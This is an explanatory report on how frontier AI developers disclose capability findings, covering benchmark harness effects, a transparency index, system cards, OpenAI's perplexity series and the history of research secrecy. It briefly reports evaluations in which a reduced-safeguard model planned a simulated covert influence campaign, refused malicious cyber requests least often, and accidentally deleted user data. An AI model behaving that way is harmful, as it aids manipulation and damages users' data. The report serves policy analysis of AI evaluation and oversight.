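# Whether frontier AI developers publish what they find about capabilities, and why outside researchers measure for themselves

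## What is a capability finding, and what does publishing one involve?

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. They test their models throughout development, partly to sell them and partly to learn whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They publish some of the results, share others only with governments or testers under contract, and keep some to themselves. Because the developers decide most of what outsiders see, universities, nonprofits and government institutes also run their own measurements. People who worry about the dangers of AI disagree about whether wide knowledge of these systems' capabilities lowers the risk or just brings more dangerous systems sooner.

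People in that disagreement tend to mix up two kinds of knowledge. A capability finding is a result about what an AI system can or cannot do, such as a test score, a pattern of failures or a measured speed-up of people's work. A capability method is knowledge of how to make a system more capable, such as a training algorithm, a data recipe or an architecture. If a training procedure raises the share of a set of software bugs that a model fixes from 40% to 60%, the 60% result is a finding and the procedure is a method.

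The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He treated openness about capabilities (what AI can do at a given time, and how soon to expect more) separately from openness about science and source code, and thought the two could have opposite effects. Openness about capabilities helps a government see when and where to step in, while open science and code spread development across more groups and countries, leaving a government less to take control of. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has used a slightly different division, between technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines). A test score doesn't fit well in either category, so the distinction between findings and methods is more useful here.

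### The terms, in the order a model meets them

While training a model, the developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints. A result from an early checkpoint may not hold for the finished model, so careful researchers report which checkpoint they tested.

Many tests use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, pointed out in a call for research on AI evaluation that a benchmark need not be fully public. Keeping some questions private helps prevent data contamination, in which a model gets an inflated score because it has trained on the questions.

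During a test, the model usually works inside a harness (many papers call it a scaffold), the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model can give, through prompts, tools, extra computation or further training.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Writers disagree about how broadly to define the term. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) apply it to any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. They worry that a narrower definition would leave out much of the use that matters for safety.

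A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually published at release. By then the developer may have been using the model for some time. Anthropic, for instance, has acknowledged wide internal use of its Mythos model during the later stages of development.

### Where a finding is also a method

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Those conditions include the harness, and improving it is one way to make a system more capable. So the distinction above is clear for a training algorithm but less clear for a test result.

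A good example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, run by the organisation ARC Prize. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company investigated a poor result for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which recorded earlier moves. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one, called compaction, that summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

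This finding about Sol in effect corrects an earlier one. It is also advice on getting more out of a model, and OpenAI recommends the two settings to outside programmers in the same post.

The effect persisted with a stronger model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% on a Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a Provider Adapter harness, which uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. ARC Prize uses the first to compare models under equal conditions and the second to show how well a model does with its maker's harness, and it now labels the two separately. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, although the two scores came from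 different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large difference.

A published harness helps a rival only if it works with other models, and some do. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment in which an automatic process improved a harness step by step until the system scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points and tools added 3.3, while the new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. The finished harness carried over to four families of models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which covers 72 runs, a strong model built harnesses for a weaker and cheaper one. These brought the weaker model closer to the level of much stronger models, mostly on sub-problems with a procedure that the builder could spell out. A company that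 publishes its harness with its score may therefore be helping its rivals.

It is less clear how much this matters for the best models. According to *Beyond the Model* (2026), the benefit of a complex harness over a simple one on SWE-bench Verified generally shrinks as models improve. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered a similar prediction for GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web search and other tools, and rejected it after testing. The most capable Anthropic model in the test gained the most from structured scaffolds at the harder level. Changing only the scaffold shifted one model's accuracy by up to 28 points.

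These results are probably compatible. A strong model makes few mistakes that a harness could fix on a test it has nearly mastered, but many on a harder test. Astra's 37-point gain fits this explanation, though nobody has tested the explanation directly across all these benchmarks. If it is right, a finding is hardest to separate from the method used to measure it on new and difficult tests, whose results people most want to see.

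### Five kinds of finding, from least to most sensitive

Developers have two reasons to hold a finding back: publishing it could enable harm, or it could hurt their business. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes both from one company's policy, which promises public information about a model's capabilities while taking care "to minimize information hazards" and to protect commercially sensitive information. The reviewers complained that the policy gave too little detail in advance about the criteria for removing information.

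A score on a public benchmark is the least sensitive kind. It advertises the product and teaches nobody how to build it.

For tests of dangerous skills, in biology or cyber attack for example, an honest result is more awkward to publish than a reassuring one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, warns against reporting only on models with their safeguards in place, since such a model looks less dangerous than it would be after someone got round them. Governments learn more from a result with the safeguards off, but attackers also learn from it which model is worth the trouble. Open Philanthropy raised a related worry, that people could optimise for a published measure of a dangerous skill.

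Full transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did during a test, are even more sensitive. They let a reader check that a success was real, but they may contain the prompts, traces of the harness and, in a biology test, the hazardous answer itself. A competitor could also use them for distillation, which trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

A forecast of the next model reveals the developer's plans. Charnock and colleagues note in their paper on internal deployment that details about model families and computing resources could alert a competitor to a new pre-training run (the longest and most expensive stage of training) well before the model's release.

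The last and most sensitive finding is a measure of how far AI speeds up the company's own research. Even so, Anthropic has published one such figure, a mean fourfold productivity gain for staff using Mythos Preview. The concern is that if competitors learn that a leading company has moved much of its computing power from customers to internal research, they may feel compelled to do the same.

This order is rough because there is no common scale for comparing the risk of misuse with concerns about commercial secrecy and racing. Misuse is the main reason the dangerous-skill tests are sensitive, while secrecy and racing are the main reasons for the forecast and the speed-up figure. A cyber result that exposed a working attack on real software would be more sensitive than most forecasts.

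### Who, when and in what detail

Openness has several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and Bostrom calls it "not a binary variable". Three of these dimensions cover most of what a developer has to decide about publishing a capability finding.

A developer can share a finding with everyone, with no one, or with a limited group such as governments, evaluators under contract or its own staff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies write a system card before internal use begins and share it, at minimum, with the staff who will use the system and with selected government bodies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements for evaluators. At one end, they send the model questions and read its replies, with minimal background information. At the other, they inspect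 and retrain the model's internals, with comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it. Permission to see information is separate from permission to publish it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four developers gave nonpublic information to METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, for one report without requiring approval of the text.

Developers also choose whether to publish before release, at release, months later or never. Anthropic disclosed benchmark results and a large jump in cyber skill for Mythos while the model was still unreleased. For models in internal use, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting new benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also suggest telling auditors and regulators about a model's family straight away and the public after a short delay. Delay works because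 a commercial secret that would help a rival in March may be common knowledge by September.

Developers also choose how much detail to publish. They can state a conclusion ("below our danger threshold"), a score, the test method or the full transcripts. Open Philanthropy wants test reports to give, among other conditions, the number of attempts, the effort spent on the scaffold and on elicitation, and the computation and time allowed. The number of attempts alone can greatly change the score. A model that succeeds at a task one time in five has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Both 20% and 89% are accurate, but a reader given only one of them, without the number of attempts, cannot tell whether it describes a single attempt or several.

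### An invented case

Suppose a company called Larkspur finishes a model in March, starts using it internally in April and plans to release it in July. Larkspur knows five things about it. The model scores 71% on a public coding benchmark. With its safeguards off, it completed six of ten simulated break-ins to an office network, compared with one for the previous model. Larkspur has the transcripts of all ten attempts. Early checkpoints suggest that the model's successor will, by winter, handle projects that take a skilled person a week. In an internal trial, Larkspur's engineers finished a set of experiments in 60% of the usual time with the model's help.

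The table gives one defensible set of choices; a more open or more guarded company would make others.

| What Larkspur knows | Who, when and in what detail | What a policymaker learns | What a rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | Everyone, at release: the score and the test conditions | The general pace of progress, little about danger | A number to beat |
| Break-in test | A government institute in May: scores and method. Everyone in July: the conclusion | Network defenders have two months to prepare | From the July notice, that this level of skill is within reach |
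| Transcripts | An evaluator under contract, in May, on Larkspur's own computers. The public, never | Through the evaluator, whether the six successes were real | Nothing, unless they leak; then prompts, working habits and material for distillation |
| Forecast | The government institute, in confidence, in May. The public, never | How long there is to write rules for the next model | Nothing, unless it leaks; then that a successor is in training and going well |
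| Research speed-up | The government institute in May: figure and method. Everyone in October: the figure | Later models may arrive faster than past trends suggest | That internal use of such a model pays off |

Leaving out detail works well for the break-in test. A minister can act on "six out of ten, up from one" without reading the transcripts, which contain most of what a competitor could copy. But someone trustworthy then has to read the transcripts on everyone else's behalf.

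Cutting detail protects the forecast and the speed-up much less. A rival would want the bare fact, and any summary that informs a policymaker would reveal it. Charnock and colleagues propose normalised or high-level summaries where these are enough. Where even a summary might contribute to a race, they propose nonpublic reports to regulators or disclosure under a confidentiality agreement. Nonpublic disclosure protects Larkspur, but it gives the institute a forecast it cannot quote in public and leaves outside researchers with no figure to check.

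## What do the developers publish about capabilities today, and what do they keep back?

Larkspur published its coding score in full but shared little about the rest. Real developers do much the same. Nearly all publish benchmark scores when they release a model, but few include the information a reader would need to check those scores. They also disclose less about dangerous skills than about useful ones.

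The broadest evidence comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies and which researchers from Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. (A foundation model is a large, general model on which people can build many products; ChatGPT and Claude both run on one.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, AI21 Labs, IBM, Midjourney, Writer, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the French developer Mistral.

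### A hundred yes-or-no questions

The index has 100 indicators, each a question about whether a company has disclosed something. Thirty-four concern what went into the model (data, labour, computing power), 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. A sufficient answer earns one point, and anything less earns none. For example, one indicator covers how the developer acquired its training data. OpenAI answered that it used public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, human trainers and researchers, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives that answer zero points.

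Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The team used public documents to write the reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Two team members scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average.

The index's final average was 40.69 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

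The two averages measure different things, so the 17-point drop between them in a year doesn't show that transparency fell by that much. Only nine indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and altered the other 36, deliberately making several stricter. A company could previously earn a point by broadly describing what its model could do, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in post-training, the later stages that adapt a model to particular kinds of work.

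The set of companies also changed, which seems to matter more than the headline figure suggests. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell by only five or six points, calculated from the individual changes available in the paper and in the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Two of the nine, IBM and Writer, improved a great deal. Much of the rest of the drop comes from four newcomers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), which averaged 21.5.

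Meta's and Mistral's scores fell furthest. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 is the better evidence of a company becoming more closed, because Meta wrote its own report in both years and so had the same opportunity to disclose information. Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 is harder to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but left it to the index team in 2025. Companies that don't write their own reports score about half as much on average as those that do, partly because the team can't find unpublished information. Mistral's flagship model had also changed, from one that anyone could download to one that Mistral keeps on its own servers.

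A few comparisons avoid these problems because the indicator stayed the same. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), but later stopped doing so. Developers therefore did disclose less in some areas, though the index can't reliably measure how much less.

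The overall score is also a poor guide to openness about capabilities, because only four of the 100 indicators are about capabilities. Five are about risks, and a company can lose points for not disclosing its water use or its organisation chart.

### Published scores that nobody can check

The four capability indicators are much more informative than the total. Twelve of the 13 companies, all but Midjourney, published evaluation results at release. Seven listed the capabilities they had trained for. Two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers could not rule out data contamination.

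Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each earned one of the four capability points, the one for publishing any results at all. The table gives their scores and those of three open-weight developers, which release their models' weights, the numbers produced by training, for anyone to download and run.

| Developer and model | Capabilities (of 4) | Risks (of 5) | The model's design and origins (of 4) | Computing power (of 9) |
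|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 (open) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek, R1 (open) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 (open) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The open-weight developers publish more about their methods, while Anthropic and OpenAI publish more of one sensitive class of findings, those about what could go wrong with their models. On this evidence, Google and xAI published little of either in 2025. The table describes mid-2025 and shouldn't be read as a current ranking, because all these models are now old and a company's habits can change between releases.

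Developers were much more willing to report what their models do well than what harm they might cause. Only four of the 13 (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results with the model. Five named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks; Google, Meta and xAI did not. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good benchmark results help sell a model, while a published risk can later help someone sue. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI, which covers areas including fairness, privacy and safety.

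Companies most consistently withhold how they train their models and what goes into them. Wan and colleagues found the least disclosure about training data and computing power, and developers disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably took the most to train. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same stock answer that the information was proprietary. This secrecy conceals methods more than findings, but it still makes the findings harder to interpret, since someone who doesn't know how much computing power went into a model can't tell whether a better score came from a better idea or from more computing power.

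### What a long system card contains

Anthropic publishes some of the longest system cards. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out with the model on September 22. It covers chemical and biological weapons, AI research, cyber attack, misuse, and the model's behaviour as an agent, when it carries out tasks on a computer by itself.

The executive summary gives Anthropic's conclusions on each of the main dangers. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones, because it shares several weaknesses that kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the higher rating. Opus 5.5 does at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. It is level with Mythos 5.1 or slightly ahead in AI research, but still "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic says outside testing supported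 this last judgement.

Some of the results are unflattering, which is a reason to take the document seriously. In Anthropic's tests without the extra safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 acting as an agent helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic also tested how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Testing with reduced safeguards addresses the concern that *STREAM (ChemBio)* raised about chemical and biological tests.

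For biology, cyber and AI research, the summary gives comparisons and judgements but no scores. To know what "at least as well as Mythos 5.1" means, a reader needs the card for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had published three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model covers two versions, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Only Fable, the version for general use, has the added safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. The summary for Opus 5.5 also states that the company's measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development because of AI, but it doesn't give the measured value. The cyber claim is about the evaluations "we report in this system card". That wording may just be ordinary caution, but it means a reader can't infer anything about tests that Anthropic might have run and not reported.

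Anthropic's announcement to customers, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is more precise about ordinary work. It reports that the model sped up every page of a web application in 39 of 40 attempts. This gives both a success rate and the number of attempts, as Open Philanthropy asked evaluators to do. The announcement also says that one tester moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in under a day, but this is an anecdote from a tester Anthropic doesn't name, about a task nobody else can repeat. Anthropic names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, among those that tested the model before release.

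Publishing test conditions in detail makes it possible to correct them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on May 28, has a change log at the front. It records that on June 3 Anthropic corrected one setting in section 8.11.3, from a limit of a million tokens to no limit. A model with no token limit has more room to try again and check its work, so the correction changes what the result means. If Anthropic had published only the score, outside readers would not have known about the setting.

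A long card can still include tests that no longer work. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reviewed Anthropic's July 2026 card and complained that the tests of the model's ability to work autonomously were fully saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. He thought Anthropic was falling back on impressions ("vibes") and saw no sign that it was building harder tests. The card did estimate the model's overall capability at 162.1 on a general index, compared with 161 for Claude Fable 5. Readers can use a single number like this to place a model on a trend, but not to learn whether it can, say, run a week-long research project without help.

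OpenAI's cards are shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi reviewed the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 and called it "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. He wasn't confident that its tests would catch a new dangerous capability. He did find some results useful, including a test of how often the model accidentally deletes a user's data, which showed about two-thirds fewer incidents than with an earlier model. OpenAI also sells a Pro version, which is the same model with far more computing power for each answer, and tests it separately only where it thinks the difference matters. Thezvi mostly accepts this, but extra computation is a form of elicitation, so where Pro wasn't tested, the published result may understate what a paying customer can do with it.

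One reviewer's impressions are weak evidence for comparing companies, and a longer card could just contain more padding. But the index supports the same conclusion. For their 2025 models, Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and those two (rewards for people who report flaws, and the deletion of user data) are unrelated to capabilities.

### Late and missing documents

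In 2025, two of the largest developers, Google and Meta, released flagship models without the usual documents. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google published the model card (its name for a system card) and technical report for Gemini 2.5 only after a significant delay. British lawmakers took up the matter because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Meta never published a technical report for Llama 4, although it had published a detailed one for Llama 2.

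When Google hurried to release Gemini 2.5, it gave customers benchmark scores at launch but published risk results only after the public was already using the model. Gemini 2.5 earned the index's point for publishing capability results at release, but not the point for risk results. The delay is a likely reason it missed the second point, though Wan and colleagues don't make that connection.

Meta didn't publish a report on Llama 4, but people could download the model and test it themselves, which isn't possible with Gemini. Outsiders could therefore recover many of the capability findings at their own expense, though not Meta's account of how it had built and tested the model. Wan and colleagues list the stages of training, the objectives of each stage and the instructions to the people who created training data among the things that Meta used to disclose and no longer does.

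A developer can also publish a card on time but leave out a fact readers need to understand it. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* tries to reconstruct which of OpenAI's products derive from which base model. A base model is the result of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text; later training turns it into a product. OpenAI keeps secret which products share a base model, so the reconstruction is a best guess. Without this information, an outsider who sees a new product do better can't tell whether OpenAI has a stronger base model or has done more with an old one. The difference matters for forecasting because the two kinds of progress may not continue at the same rate.

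### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI released some of the information it had kept secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates the post to November 22.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a document that it hasn't trained on and notes, at each point, what probability the model had assigned to the token that actually comes next. For a document of N tokens, the log-perplexity L is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

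L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in the next, L is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04, and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that gave every right token a probability of 1 would have an L of 0.

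OpenAI's test set is a sample of its internal code. The next table gives the values Pachocki names and the typical probability of the right token that each implies. Each probability is a geometric mean, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with that level |
|---|---|---|---|
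| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, unnamed | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further large gains, of a kind OpenAI can't predict |

The steps look small compared with the changes in what the models can do. This is partly because some of any text is unpredictable, so the lowest achievable score is above zero by an unknown amount. Pachocki expects each small gain to mean more as models approach that score.

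The improvement was uneven. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 is close to GPT-4 on the plot, although almost three years separate them. The scores began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2 and a further internal model. Pachocki attributes the steep drop in 2026 mostly to long-running research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing some of the research.

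The flat stretch is also the best argument against relying on this measure alone. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's models went from chatting to solving hard problems by reasoning at length, but a policymaker who watched only the perplexity of the base models would have concluded that little was happening. Pachocki concedes that reasoning in steps makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The series can still help separate two sources of progress that a benchmark score combines. On this evidence, most of OpenAI's gains up to late 2025 came from training after the base model was finished, while in 2026 the base models were improving quickly.

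The researcher Toby Ord also worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the test set is small. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one produces longer tokens, which are each harder to predict, and OpenAI hasn't corrected for this, the later models look worse than they should and some of the flat stretch isn't real. The link between perplexity and particular skills is even looser. Pachocki grants that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Thezvi adds that perplexity and mathematical skill would move together even without a causal link, because everything about these models has been improving at once.

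Companies rarely publish anything like this series. Frontier developers normally treat measurements from pretraining as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The series also applies the same kind of measurement to every generation since GPT-3.5, whereas most benchmarks go out of date within a few years. It reveals no training method, but competitors can learn from it how fast OpenAI's base models are improving and that the company has a stronger one internally, which makes it about as sensitive as the forecast. Pachocki accepts that competitors will see more clearly where OpenAI stands, and thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify this. He wants developers to agree on perplexity levels that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches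 Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he proposed no first limit and no date. OpenAI had made a similar disclosure in September, when it released data on how far its models speed up its own research, as *Research acceleration the view inside OpenAI* records.

The series meets one of the index's standards for capability results because OpenAI has kept the test code out of training, which deals with the overlap problem that no company in the index had addressed. But it falls short on another, because the code is private and outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Microsoft is an exception, having run its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same code with OpenAI's permission. It reported 0.819, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are directly comparable. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested that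 other developers use bits per byte, which divides a model's total prediction error by the size of the text instead of the number of tokens. They would also need a test set that all of them could use and none had trained on.

Thezvi thinks that Anthropic and Google should publish their own series without waiting for any of this, because the trend within one company's models matters most at first. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, argues that OpenAI's release proves the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. That doesn't quite follow, because OpenAI itself described the release as having a drawback worth accepting. Thezvi also sees a legal obstacle for Anthropic, which has just sold shares to the public for the first time. It is in a quiet period until December 14, and new disclosures during that period carry legal risk.

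## Why did the developers become less open?

The companies that now keep their methods secret once published much of their work. OpenAI set out to make its findings public and free of royalties, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*. In 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since publicly given two reasons between them for publishing less: preventing harm and protecting a commercial lead. Scientists at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, have described a third, avoiding embarrassment.

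Each motive would give a company reason to withhold different information. A company that wants to prevent harm would withhold whatever would help an attacker, and perhaps whatever would bring dangerous systems sooner, but it has no reason to hide a poor test score. A company that wants to protect its lead would withhold its methods, its plans and the amount of computing power it uses, at least until rivals had worked them out. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment would hide failures and unfavourable comparisons, whether or not anyone could misuse or copy them. What a company withholds is therefore some evidence of its motives, though weak evidence when two motives would lead it to withhold the same thing.

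### OpenAI's charter and GPT-2

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. OpenAI gave no commercial reason in the charter for publishing less.

OpenAI acted on that expectation within a year. Its post *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and quoted the charter's sentence on publishing. OpenAI released a technical paper, the benchmark results and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. In the same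 post, it urged governments to measure the progress of AI capabilities more systematically.

OpenAI didn't expect the secrecy around GPT-2 to last. The model was mostly a larger version of an earlier one, with over ten times the parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and data, and OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce it. To gain time, it released four versions over nine months, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones early to partners who studied misuse and detection.

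OpenAI used the delay to look for evidence of harm. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported that the company monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse but almost nobody preparing for it. They thought press coverage of the original announcement had prompted the discussion, which suggests that a public warning can attract people interested in misuse. They cautioned that state-backed groups are hard to observe. Meanwhile, a group at Brown University built and published a similar model. A student in Munich had planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer stop a motivated group.

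In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but he credits the episode with teaching the company to release successive models gradually so that society can adapt to each one. He is probably right about how GPT-2 turned out, but nobody knew that in February 2019, so the precaution could still have been sensible.

### GPT-4 and the competitive reason

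By March 2023 OpenAI was citing competition as well as safety as a reason for secrecy. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". In an interview with The Verge, quoted on downes.ca, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, called both reasons "self evident". He said that competition was the weightier reason at the time and that safety would become more important as models became more powerful.

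OpenAI's finances had changed since the charter. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 with $1 billion from Microsoft, whose investment had passed $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. Microsoft was to receive a share of future profits, so OpenAI's methods had become valuable to its investors.

OpenAI still published many of its findings about GPT-4, including poor results. It reported scores on more than thirty exams and exam sections. The model scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam but below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. For each exam, OpenAI also ran a version without the questions that GPT-4 had seen in training, and reported the lower of the two scores. When it found that parts of one benchmark had accidentally been included in the training data, it left that benchmark out of the results.

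Two years later, no company in the transparency index, including OpenAI, disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, though the index may require more than OpenAI published in 2023. One explanation is that checking for overlap takes work and tends to make a score look worse. Safety doesn't explain the missing figures, and competition hardly does, since a rival would learn very little from an overlap figure.

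The GPT-4 report also shows how a company can publish a finding about training without the method behind it. OpenAI trained much smaller models in a similar way, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted a curve to their results:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here L is a model's average error in predicting OpenAI's internal code, much the same measurement that Pachocki published for later models in 2026. C is the computing power used in training, and c is the error that would remain however large C became. The constants a, b and c all come from the fit. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the forecast closely matched the final error. But OpenAI scaled the published graph to make GPT-4's computing power equal 1, so readers can see that the forecast worked but not how much computing power GPT-4 needed.

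OpenAI promised further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It didn't name these outsiders or set a date. In the accompanying system card, it also discussed "acceleration risk", the possibility that a launch would intensify the race between developers, and considered quieter publicity to reduce that risk.

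### Anthropic's worry about speeding up progress

Anthropic's main stated reason for not publishing was that it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which came out in the same month as GPT-4, divides the company's research into three areas. One is capabilities work, which makes models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish this work. It also tries to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)".

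The remark about demonstrations implies that fear of harm can be a reason to withhold findings as well as methods. A demonstration doesn't explain how to build a system, but it shows rivals that the result is possible and worth pursuing. Anyone who believes that such knowledge speeds up progress has a reason to keep even a plain test result quiet.

As an example of its own restraint, Anthropic said that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only after the gap between the model and the public state of the art had narrowed. This is better evidence of sincerity than a refusal to publish training methods, because a company that holds back a product can lose customers, while keeping a method secret also protects the company from competitors. But a young company may also have had ordinary reasons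 to wait, so the example supports Anthropic's account but doesn't prove it.

The policy never covered all of Anthropic's methods. The second area, which the company calls alignment capabilities, consists of algorithms for making models more helpful, honest and harmless. It includes Constitutional AI, a technique that reduces the need for human feedback in training. Anthropic has published some of these techniques. It concedes that such techniques are often economically valuable but still regards them as safety research, partly because safer and more useful models could encourage other developers to invest in safety.

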